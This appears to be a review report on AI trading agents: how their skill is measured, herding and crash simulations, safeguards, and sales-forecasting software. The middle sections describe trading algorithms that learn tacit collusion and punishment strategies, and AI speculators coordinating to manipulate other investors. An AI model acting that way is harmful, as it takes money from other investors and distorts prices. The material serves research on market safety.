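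Hua and colleagues review two attempts to measure the problem. The first, *Profit Mirage*, compares an agent's results before and after its model's cutoff, and finds smaller gains after it, when the model can't have read about the outcome. Harder markets in the later period may also have reduced the gains, so the paper also tests agents on altered evidence. For example, a tester might turn a good earnings report into a bad one. An agent that reasons from the report should then be less likely to recommend buying, while one that relies on a memorized price rise may recommend it anyway. The agents in the study relied partly on memorized outcomes.

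The second, KTD-FIN, tests agents on Chinese shares and hides the companies' ticker symbols and the dates. Hiding them changed the agents' decisions. This is suggestive but not proof, because a model can also use a ticker for legitimate information, such as what the company makes. KTD-FIN splits each agent's return into the parts due to the whole market, a general style such as favouring small companies, and the choice of individual shares. Most of the return came from the market and style, which an investor can buy cheaply through index funds.

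Another benchmark, StockBench, uses past prices but tries to exclude any that the models could have learned in training. Most of the agents tested on it struggled to beat a buy-and-hold strategy.

### Results in live markets

Live tests avoid memory leakage because future prices cannot be in a model's training data. In DeepFund, an early live test, agents traded five large US shares for 24 days, and most of the models lost money. Holding cash and diversifying mattered more than fluent analysis. AI-Trader covered US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. It found that generally capable models did not reliably trade well, and that agents with good risk control did best across the three markets.

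Qian and colleagues' Agent Market Arena gives more detailed results. It paired each of four agent designs with each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, each of the 20 combinations made one decision a day on each of four assets, using simulated money at real prices.

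| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Worst agent | Agents that beat buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla shares | +46.9% | +40.8% | −38.7% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin shares | −6.9% | +23.7% | −13.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | −14.5% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | −13.1% | 5 of 20 |

Agents beat buying and holding in only 23 of the 80 results that Qian and colleagues report, which contradicts their conclusion that agents "consistently outperform" it. Sixteen of those 23 were on BioMarin, the only asset whose price fell. An agent that often holds cash or bets on a fall will beat buying and holding whenever the price drops, even if it has no skill.

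The scoring may have understated the agents' returns. The paper describes "hold" as keeping the current position, but its formula gives a return of zero for that day. If the software follows the formula, an agent that bought Tesla and then held it was scored as earning nothing on the days it held, which would make its results look much too low in a rising market. However, the formula also leaves out trading costs, which overstates the returns of agents that trade a lot.

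The study's other main conclusion is that an agent's design matters more than its model. TradeAgent's Tesla results weaken that conclusion because they varied widely by model, from a loss of 38.7% with GPT-4.1 to a gain of 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another design, HedgeFundAgent, had the same result on each asset with all five models, to two decimal places. Qian and colleagues credit its many specialised sub-agents with smoothing out differences between models, but it seems more likely that the models had almost no influence on its trades, or that something in the set-up was broken. Ten of the 23 wins came from this design, but they are only two distinct results, each counted five times.

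All five models are much older than those Robinhood now offers, and newer ones may well trade better. Higher scores on general tests are weak evidence that they do, because LiveTradeBench, which tested models live on US shares and prediction markets, found that such scores did not predict trading results.

More recent evidence comes from Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah et al., 2026) reports on four of the company's own agents, which made 2,627 trades between February and August 2026. The company simulated most trades at live prices and placed real orders for 18%. The average trade gained 0.05% after an assumed fee of 0.09%, so real costs of 0.14% would have eliminated the profit.

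One of the four agents earned more than their combined profit, because the other three together lost money. It made only 178 trades, about three-quarters of which were bets on falling prices, in a period when the market at one point dropped 29%. Its profit may reflect skill, or its strategy may have suited those months.

### What a short test can show

Two months of trading say very little about skill. The formula that gave the Sharpe ratio a standard error of 0.447 in a five-year backtest gives a far larger one for Agent Market Arena, which covered 42 trading days for shares, or one-sixth of a year:

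1/√(1/6) = √6 ≈ 2.45.

An agent with no skill could therefore easily score 2 or −2. If all 20 combinations had no skill and their results were independent, the best would still average about 1.87 × 2.45 ≈ 4.6 on a given asset, which would look outstanding in an advertisement.

A high Sharpe ratio can come from very little profit. Qian and colleagues highlight a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 on Bitcoin as evidence that an agent's memory helps it adapt to volatile markets. The agent had earned 0.44% in two months, with an annualized volatility of 1.08%. One winning day and 41 days with no gain or loss would produce exactly those figures.

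Longer tests give better evidence of an agent's trading skill, but the evidence builds slowly. Even an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be extraordinary, needs a year of testing before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. Developers replace their models faster than that, so customers will often have to choose a model before anyone has had time to measure its trading skill. Testing on more assets adds less evidence than the number of assets suggests, because many of them rise and fall together.

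Simulated orders don't move prices, and the simulation may assume that someone is always willing to trade. PolyBench, which tested forecasts on a prediction market, found that accurate and confident models did not necessarily make a profit, and that their ranking changed considerably once the benchmark accounted for how much they could buy at each price. A trial with one small account also can't show what happens when thousands of agents make the same trade.

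Short tests are much better at finding faults. A few days may be enough to reveal that an agent sends orders twice, misreads its balance or ignores a limit, and these findings don't depend on whether the market went up. Hygentra's records are useful for finding such faults. Each trade had a declared stop-loss, a price at which the software would sell to limit the damage, and 97.5% of the money lost on losing trades fell within those limits. But from 13 to 25 August, a configuration setting switched off the software that enforced the stops.

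## What happens when many automated traders share a market

A trading agent can follow sensible rules and still help cause a crash if many others make the same trade at the same time.

### How orders add up

When some traders buy and others sell, most of their orders cancel out, and only the difference between the two sides pushes the price. Suppose that *n* traders each place an order with variance σ², and that each pair of orders has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is

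nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Suppose 400 traders each buy or sell one share with equal probability, so that σ² = 1. If they decide independently, the standard deviation of their net total is √400 = 20 shares. If the correlation between each pair of traders is 0.5, the standard deviation is √80,200 ≈ 283 shares. The typical imbalance is 14 times as large, even though each trader still trades only one share. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice between any two traders, more than doubles the imbalance to about 45 shares.

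Orders can become correlated because traders copy one another, use the same model or read the same news. Traders may also react to the price itself, which can start a spiral where sales push the price down and the lower price triggers more sales. Correlated orders can also cushion a crash, if the traders all buy when a share becomes too cheap.

Some evidence suggests that language models make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Under the formula above, a correlation of about 0.68 would have that effect. The paper also cites a simulated market in which more capable models acted more alike, so using more capable models may not solve the problem.

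### The 2010 Flash Crash

The best-known failure of this kind happened on 6 May 2010, long before language-model agents existed. US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint account that September.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they were also selling, to get rid of the contracts they had bought.

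These firms then traded the same contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, and the fund's software responded by selling faster. High volume usually means a market can absorb large orders, but much of this volume came from firms passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, the futures price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.

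At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's software kept selling for several more minutes.

Meanwhile, the trouble spread to individual shares. Many automated market makers, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, paused trading when sudden price moves exceeded their internal limits. The pauses protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers, so some sell orders were filled at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Shares in a few large companies sold for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

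The regulators blamed the interaction between the fund's large order and the traders who reacted to it. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of the volume while it was running. Kirilenko and other economists later concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Other researchers argued that market makers had been losing money for hours to better-informed traders and were already withdrawing.

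In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had been placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to give a false impression of supply. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders probably added to the selling pressure, but he had used the technique on many other days without a crash. Most of these explanations are compatible, since they describe different parts of a market that had too few buyers left.

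### Do language models follow the crowd?

Many economists define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. In 2009 the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment on herding with 32 financial professionals, who traded an asset one after another. Each received a private hint about the asset's value, saw the earlier trades, and could buy, sell or do nothing.

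Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The models decided rationally, by following their private hints, 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their hints because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

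These results are reassuring about bubbles, which can grow when people buy only because others are buying. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) likewise found that language models did not reliably produce the large bubbles seen in experiments with people.

Two changes to the instructions weakened the result. Following other traders can be profitable when they know more, and the models made too little use of the information in those traders' decisions. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models followed earlier trades when that was profitable, although they were still reluctant to join the crowd. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance.

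The second change was to the colours of the hints, which were neutral in the original experiment. Using green for a probable high value and red for a probable low one made little difference, but swapping the two left very few rational decisions. This could easily happen in practice, because Chinese trading screens show rising prices in red. If thousands of agents share a model, a misleading label in a popular data feed could lead them all to make the same mistake.

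Each trader in the experiment also received a separate hint, which introduced some variety. Agents that read the same headline may all sell without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave that risk aside, and Lee (2026) lists shared models, collusion and market concentration as separate causes of correlated trading.

### When investors run for the exit

Investors in a fund have a reason to watch one another even if they never copy a trade. If many withdraw money at once, the fund may have to sell its assets cheaply, which leaves less for those who stay. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulate this problem with AI investors.

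In theory, all investors should withdraw if the fund's investments are weak and stay if they are strong. In between, each does best by doing what the others do, so either outcome can sustain itself.

The first group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The software estimates the reward from each action and updates its estimates as it tries different actions. These investors coordinated well, but when the fund could default, they all withdrew even if its investments were strong.

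A simple example shows why. Suppose that staying pays $1.20 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of $1.08, while withdrawing always pays $1. The software starts with the correct estimate of $1.08 and moves it one-fifth of the way towards each new result. After one default, the estimate falls to

1.08 + 0.2 × (0 − 1.08) ≈ 0.86.

Withdrawing now looks better than staying, and if the software rarely tries staying again, it has few chances to correct the mistake. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

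The second group used language models, which estimated the average payoff by reasoning about the rules. Default risk therefore barely affected them, and they never withdrew when investments were strong. In the uncertain middle range, however, their predictions of what the others would do differed, even though the models and instructions were identical. Some withdrew and others stayed, which made total withdrawals hard to predict.

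*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy. When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the investments, the models' expectations converged and they took the same action. This is surprising, since different information might be expected to produce more disagreement. The private information gave each model a basis for predicting the others, which the shared facts had not. But acting alike helps only when the shared action is a good one, and Q-learning investors, who also acted alike, were worse off for it.

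### Safeguards missing from trading agents

Wang and Saxena examined the designs of language-model traders before testing how the traders behave in groups. Their framework, FARSIGHT, rates 15 published designs on four measures of robustness and five of security. The robustness measures cover whether an agent can anticipate a crash, react quickly, limit its losses and recover afterwards.

No design earned full marks on any robustness measure, and 39 of the 60 robustness ratings were zero. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. That is a serious weakness in a system such as TradingAgents, a popular open-source design whose fastest configuration took more than 240 seconds per decision. The security ratings were somewhat better, but designs earned full marks only where they lacked the vulnerable feature, such as a connection to outside tools.

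A zero means the paper did not describe a safeguard, so a working product may still have one. The scoring also involved judgement, even with a detailed checklist. In a parallel assessment, a language model's ratings differed from the human experts' ratings in 53% of cases.

Wang and Saxena therefore also inspected the code of the seven designs whose code was public. Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched for each safeguard in three separate runs, and the researchers resolved disagreements by reading the code. The ratings based on the papers matched those based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases. In most mismatches the code received the better rating, partly because none of the seven releases could place an order. The danger returns when someone connects one of these research prototypes to a brokerage account.

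None of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. The QuantAgent release lacked both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper described. Two releases ran model-written code directly on the user's computer, without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what the code can reach). A customer who installs one of these programs could reasonably believe that it has protections it lacks.

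### How 400 agents crash a simulated market

To see what harm the lack of safeguards might cause, Wang and Saxena first measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model managed 300 shares and made 324 decisions. Half of the market situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold everything. Without a headline, the models differed more. Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after a 6% fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its shares were at a loss.

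The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes. Luna was far more careful with a 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account about explosions at the White House, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President" instead. The name apparently led it to recall the original hoax, so memory leakage can distort this kind of test too.

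The simulated market had one stock with a true value of $100. Value traders bought below that price and sold above it. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. It chose each action with the same probability as the model it represented. Prices became more sensitive to orders as volatility rose, as they did in 2010.

The fake report caused the share price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. In a typical crash, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, although the share's true value had not changed. The agents' owners lost money because their agents had sold near the bottom.

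The speed of selling affected the price more than the number of shares sold. The value traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price was below $100. If one seller spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should settle about 200/80 = $2.50 below $100. The simulated drop was 2.6%. The 400 agents together also owned 120,000 shares, but if they all sell within 240 seconds, the rate is 500 a second and the expected drop is $6.25. The simulated drop averaged 9.6%, probably because the agents' orders sometimes arrived in bunches and each order moved the price more once the market became volatile.

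Agents could also worsen a crash that someone else had started. A sell-off modelled on the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. With Luna agents, the fall stayed at 9.2% because Luna did not react to price changes alone. The fall deepened to 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, so a faster model would have made this crash worse.

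### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards. A fast stop froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the language model. Hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A second-source rule blocked agents from acting on a headline until another source had confirmed it. They also simulated a kind of circuit breaker, the pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies.

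The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The large sale is the one of 120,000 shares.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second-source rule only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
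| Fast stop only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three agent safeguards | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fake headline never triggered the exchange pause. The pause rule compares the current price with the average over the previous five minutes, and because orders arrived over four minutes, the average fell along with the price. The second-source rule worked only against false news, and its perfect score depends on the second source being independent. When another outlet copied the hoax and half of the agents accepted it as true, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

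The effect of a hard limit depended heavily on whether agents kept or sold their shares when they reached it. In the successful version, an agent that lost 3% stopped trading and kept its shares. A conventional stop-loss sells the shares at that point. When all the agents had a stop-loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price falling by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own triggers. A stop-loss that limits one investor's losses can still be very dangerous when many investors use the same one.

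The fast stop also halted agents when there was no shock, an average of 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour for 400 Gemini agents. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms and still gave most of the protection.

### Learning to collude without a conversation

Crowded selling by automated traders hurts their own customers. The traders can also learn to act together in ways that benefit them at other investors' expense. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed this in simulations with reinforcement-learning traders that could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

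Suppose two traders know a share is worth $110 when its price is $100, and every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price they both pay by $1. If they compete, each does best to buy about 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $1,111. If they hold back and buy 250 each, the price reaches only $105 and each makes $1,250. But each is tempted to cheat, because a trader who buys 375 while the other buys 250 makes $1,406.

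*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) summarises two routes to this kind of restraint that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found. The first is a price-trigger strategy. Neither trader can see the other's orders, but a price above $105 suggests that someone has bought too much. Both then trade aggressively for a while, which cuts their profits to $1,111 a round. A trader who cheats gains $156 but loses $139 in each round of punishment, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable. Traders can learn this pattern by trial and error, without anyone programming a threat.

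The second route works much like the hot stove effect and requires no threats. A trader tries a large order, loses money because of unrelated price movements, and gives up on large orders. If the other traders learn the same lesson, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would in competition. Anand and colleagues call this result "win-win" for the algorithms, in contrast to the harmful withdrawals in their experiment.

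With collusion, the price in the example stops at $105 instead of $106.67, so other investors who sell to the two traders receive less, and the price is a worse guide to the true value of $110. Real markets have more competitors and change more often, which should make collusion harder to learn. The simulations show that collusion is possible but don't measure how common it is in real markets.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presented newer research by Dou and Goldstein on speculators that plan ahead. They found that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, which are people or programs that buy because the price has risen or sell because it has fallen. In the simplest version, speculators buy more than their information justifies, wait for the rising price to attract those investors,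 and then sell to them.

FARSIGHT's DeepSeek agents sold when prices fell, so a speculator could profit by selling borrowed shares, waiting for the agents to sell as well, and buying the shares back at a lower price.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

The results of the Federal Reserve and FARSIGHT experiments seem to conflict on whether language models behave well in a crowd, but much of the difference comes from what the traders knew. Hansen and Lee gave each trader different information and found little copying, while Wang and Saxena gave them the same headline and found that nearly all of them sold. Both results can be correct, because an agent may be better than a person at resisting the crowd and still be one of many near-identical agents. In the ECB experiment, agents with the same information did not always act the same way, particularly when the best choice depended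 on guessing what others would do.

Customers' instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. Lopez-Lira found that language-model traders followed their assigned strategy even when it lost money, and that a simulated market could be stable or form bubbles depending on the mix of strategies. Wang and Saxena tested this by giving the agents five different investor personalities. This cut the share of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents that crashed after the fake headline from 92% to 4%. But all runs with 400 agents still crashed, and the trend-following personality made Luna agents worsen price falls they had previously ignored.

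Varying the agents' decision cycles between 60 and 600 seconds also reduced crashes. With 400 agents, the market crashed in 13% of runs instead of all of them, though with 600 agents it still crashed in 97%. Many real customers have to approve each trade, which would spread orders out much more and give some people time to check the news.

The simulated market was also small, comparable to the market for a thinly traded share. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep, and note that this is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026. But each simulated investor had $30,000 in the same share, so 1,500 of them would hold $45 million of it. Robinhood's customers own many different shares, and some have far less money. A crash in one small company's shares is therefore much more plausible than a market-wide crash like the one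 in 2010.

Real markets have defences that were missing from the simulation. A company can deny a false report within minutes, and professional investors may buy more aggressively when they spot a mistake. But these investors may also stop buying, as the market makers did in 2010, in which case the simulation is too optimistic.

Surveys suggest that most financial firms have not yet given agents the freedom that these scenarios require. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions and 46% let them act within set restrictions, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms whose agents trade freely may be smaller.

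In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that deep-learning traders with an unconstrained profit objective might collude or destabilise markets (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

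Central banks are now running their own simulations. In a joint project described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank place language-model portfolio managers in an artificial market alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints. They also want to find out what makes the managers' decisions more or less correlated, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions help. The project was still under way in June 2026.

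## How sales forecasts decide what shops and factories order

Replenishment software decides when a shop reorders stock and how much. Like a trading agent, it buys based on predictions, but many of the goods it buys spoil. The shop throws food away if it orders too much and runs out if it orders too little.

### From sales history to an order

*Sustainable food supply chains* (Kiil, Dreyer and colleagues, 2018) describes how a large Norwegian grocery chain orders automatically. The tills send each store's sales to the wholesaler. The wholesaler's software looks for patterns, such as busy weekends, and forecasts sales up to the next delivery. It then adds a minimum amount that keeps the display looking full. The total is called the order-up-to level.

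Suppose the software forecasts that a store will sell 40 bags of apples before the next delivery and is set to keep at least 12 on display, so the order-up-to level is 52. If the store has 20 bags, it needs 32 more, and if apples come in crates of 10 bags, the software proposes four crates. The manager can accept or change the proposal. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that managers at one supermarket chain consistently changed such proposals.

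The software often estimates the number of bags in the store by subtracting recorded sales and waste from past deliveries. If shoplifters have taken 15 of the 20 bags, the software still counts 20 and orders too few.

Forecasts also depend on the plans the retailer enters into the software. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, tested forecasting methods on public sales data from four retailers. When they removed planned prices, promotions and events from the inputs to one of the best methods, its forecasts for the affected periods fell by 4% to 73%, depending on the data. An employee who forgets to enter a promotion can therefore cause a large shortage even with an excellent forecasting model.

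### How much to order when demand is uncertain

A forecast of 100 sales is the middle of a range. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it will fall between about 74 and 126 on four days in five. The shop has to choose one order quantity from that range.

The standard answer is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *Cu* be the cost of having one unit too few and *Co* the cost of having one too many. The shop should order the quantity that covers demand with probability

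Cu / (Cu + Co).

This is because each extra unit ordered saves the shop *Cu* if demand is high enough to sell it and costs *Co* if it goes to waste. Adding units is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost, which happens at this probability.

Take fruit that a shop buys for $2, sells for $3 and throws away at the end of the day. A missed sale costs $1 of profit and an unsold unit costs $2, so the probability is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. On this bell curve, the matching quantity is 0.43 standard deviations below the mean:

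100 − 0.43 × 20 ≈ 91.

The table compares this order with some alternatives.

| Situation | Order | Average unsold per day | Average profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean demand 100, newsvendor order | 91 | 4 | $78 |
| Mean demand 100, shop orders the mean | 100 | 8 | $76 |
| Mean demand falls to 60 and nobody notices | 91 | 32 | −$4 |
| Mean demand falls to 60 and the shop adjusts | 51 | 4 | $38 |

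Applying the rule instead of ordering the mean earns the shop only $2 more a day. Failing to notice the fall in demand costs it $42 a day, so in this example keeping the forecast up to date matters much more than fine-tuning the order.

The best order depends heavily on the costs. Iyer and Dabbeeru ran simulations in which each missing unit cost 4 and each surplus unit cost 1. The rule then gives a probability of 0.8, so the shop in the example should order 117 units instead of 91. Costs like these might apply to tinned food, which a shop can still sell the next day.

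Retailers rarely know these costs precisely. With an order of 91, the fruit sells out on two days in three, which is right if a missed sale costs only $1. If disappointed customers start shopping elsewhere, the true cost is higher and the shop should order more.

### Empty shelves hide demand

Tills record sales, so they don't count customers who leave because the item they wanted is out of stock. Software that treats sales as demand will therefore forecast too little demand.

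In the fruit shop, this can get worse over time. With an order of 91 and true mean demand of 100, average sales are about 87. Sales also vary less than demand, because they can never exceed 91. If the software recalculates the mean and standard deviation from these sales and applies the newsvendor rule again, it orders 83. The shop then sells out even more often, and the next order falls to 78. Demand has not changed, but the low orders prevent the sales that would have corrected the forecast.

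One remedy is to estimate the missing sales from the time the shelf emptied. For example, if a shop is open for 12 hours and sells all 80 of its units in the first eight, it might have sold 120 over the full day with enough stock. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba uses the time of the stockout in this way. The estimate can be wrong if customers tend to come at particular times of day, and nobody can check it directly.

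Stockouts can also reduce demand. *Retailer response to wholesale stockouts* (2019) analysed four years of orders at a tool wholesaler and linked stockouts to lower later sales. A forecast that was too low can then become accurate because customers now order less.

### Why orders swing more than sales

A shop's orders usually vary more than its sales, and orders further up the supply chain vary more still. This is called the bullwhip effect.

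Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a day. It forecasts daily sales by averaging the last five days, and it keeps enough stock, including deliveries on the way, to cover two days of forecast sales. One day it sells 110. The average rises by 2, so the shop needs 4 more units in stock. It orders 114 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to raise the stock. Five days later, the busy day drops out of the average and the shop orders only 96. Customers bought 10 extra units once, but the supplier received one order 14 above normal and a later one 4 below normal.

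Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, derived a lower bound for the effect:

variance of orders / variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

Here *p* is the number of periods in the average and *L* is the lead time, counted so that an order placed on Monday evening and delivered on Wednesday morning has a lead time of 2. For the shop in the example, the bound is

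1 + (2 × 2)/5 + (2 × 2²)/5² = 2.12.

The standard deviation of the shop's orders is therefore at least 46% higher than that of its sales. This lower bound holds if demand on one day is independent of demand on the next and the shop can return surplus stock for free. Extra stock held for safety makes the swings in orders larger, because the shop also adjusts that stock as its estimate of the variation changes.

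A longer average reduces the problem. With 20 days instead of five, the bound falls to 1.22. But if mean demand drops from 100 to 60, the average takes 20 days to reflect the full change, and the shop orders too much in the meantime.

The effect multiplies along a supply chain. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each forecast by averaging the orders they received over the last five periods, and each has a lead time of two periods. The factory's orders then have at least 2.12³ ≈ 9.5 times the variance of customer demand. Simchi-Levi shows in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* that sharing the shop's forecast with the other two reduces this variance. Under the same settings, and leaving out safety stock, the ratio falls to about 6.3. Simchi-Levi also warns that more complicated forecasting techniques can increase the swings in orders, so more advanced software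 won't necessarily make orders steadier.

### From M5 to pretrained models

The M5 competition of 2020 was a turning point for machine learning in sales forecasting. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of sales figures from the US retailer Walmart, ranging from a single product in a single store to the total for all the stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). Machine-learning methods improved on the benchmarks by up to about 20%. Almost all of the top 50 entries used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

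However, only 7.5% of the teams beat the best simple benchmark, an average of past sales that gives recent days more weight. A retailer without a skilled forecasting team could easily have done worse with machine learning than with that formula.

LightGBM has to train on a retailer's own records. Newer pretrained models train on large datasets from many fields, such as prices, energy use and weather, and can forecast series that were not in their training data. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) names TimeGPT as an early example. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) combined the two approaches by training a pretrained model further on the M5 data.

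Iyer and Dabbeeru compared several pretrained models with LightGBM in October 2026. They also built a "world model", which keeps a running description of each product and updates it based on planned prices and promotions. The table shows average errors on part of the Walmart data. A forecaster who assumed that each day's sales would equal the previous day's would get an error of roughly 1.

| Forecasting method | Error |
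|---|---|
| Average of LightGBM and the world model | 0.658 |
| LightGBM | 0.697 |
| World model | 0.709 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.964 |
| Sales one season earlier | 1.146 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 1.184 |

The researchers tuned LightGBM and the world model to each data set but ran the pretrained models as published, which gave the first two an advantage. On a smaller data set of breakfast foods, TimesFM did slightly better than LightGBM when it also received the planned prices and promotions, but the average of the LightGBM and world model forecasts was more accurate still.

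Another pretrained model, Timestral, did far worse. In a year-ahead test with planned prices and promotions, it forecast between 1.4 and 18.7 times what the shops sold. A few extreme values in its forecast ranges probably caused much of the error, because the researchers averaged each whole range into a single number. An ordering system that used this number without a sensible upper limit could fill a warehouse with unwanted stock.

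When Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the products out of LightGBM's training, its forecasts for those products were as low as two-thirds of actual sales, while the world model's were within 11%. They didn't test products with no sales history, or run the pretrained models separately on the excluded products. The second test would be useful because a pretrained model needs no training on any of a shop's products.

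The forecast ranges were reliable for individual products in individual stores, where the 80% ranges contained about 79% of sales on average. For whole stores, they contained only 65–68%. A manager who uses a whole-store range to plan staffing will see sales fall outside it about a third of the time, instead of the expected one time in five.

### Effects on waste and availability

Field studies suggest that automated ordering can reduce waste, but the benefit depends on the product. Kiil and colleagues compared automatic and manual ordering for 54 products in 21 similar Norwegian stores. Automatic ordering reduced waste by up to 20% without making products less available. The reduction was largest for products with a shelf life of 51 to 110 days. For products that lasted less than 30 days, the reduction was small or waste increased.

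The ordering formula probably explains much of this difference, because it ignored shelf life. It counted 20 bags of salad that expire tonight the same as 20 fresh bags, so it could leave the store short the next morning. In *Automatic replenishment of perishables in grocery retailing* (Kiil, Hvolby and colleagues, 2018), a rule that accounted for remaining shelf life better balanced waste and availability.

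Newer products are designed for fresh food. The Pacific Coast Collaborative's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Food Waste in Grocery Retail* (2022) reports that two US chains cut food waste by an average of 14.8% per store in trials covering more than 1,300 stores. The case study gives no waste figures for similar stores without the software, so some of the reduction may have had other causes. The vendors, Afresh and Shelf Engine, also helped prepare it. Still, it is more informative than RELEX Solutions' claim that its customers typically reduce spoilage by 10–40%.

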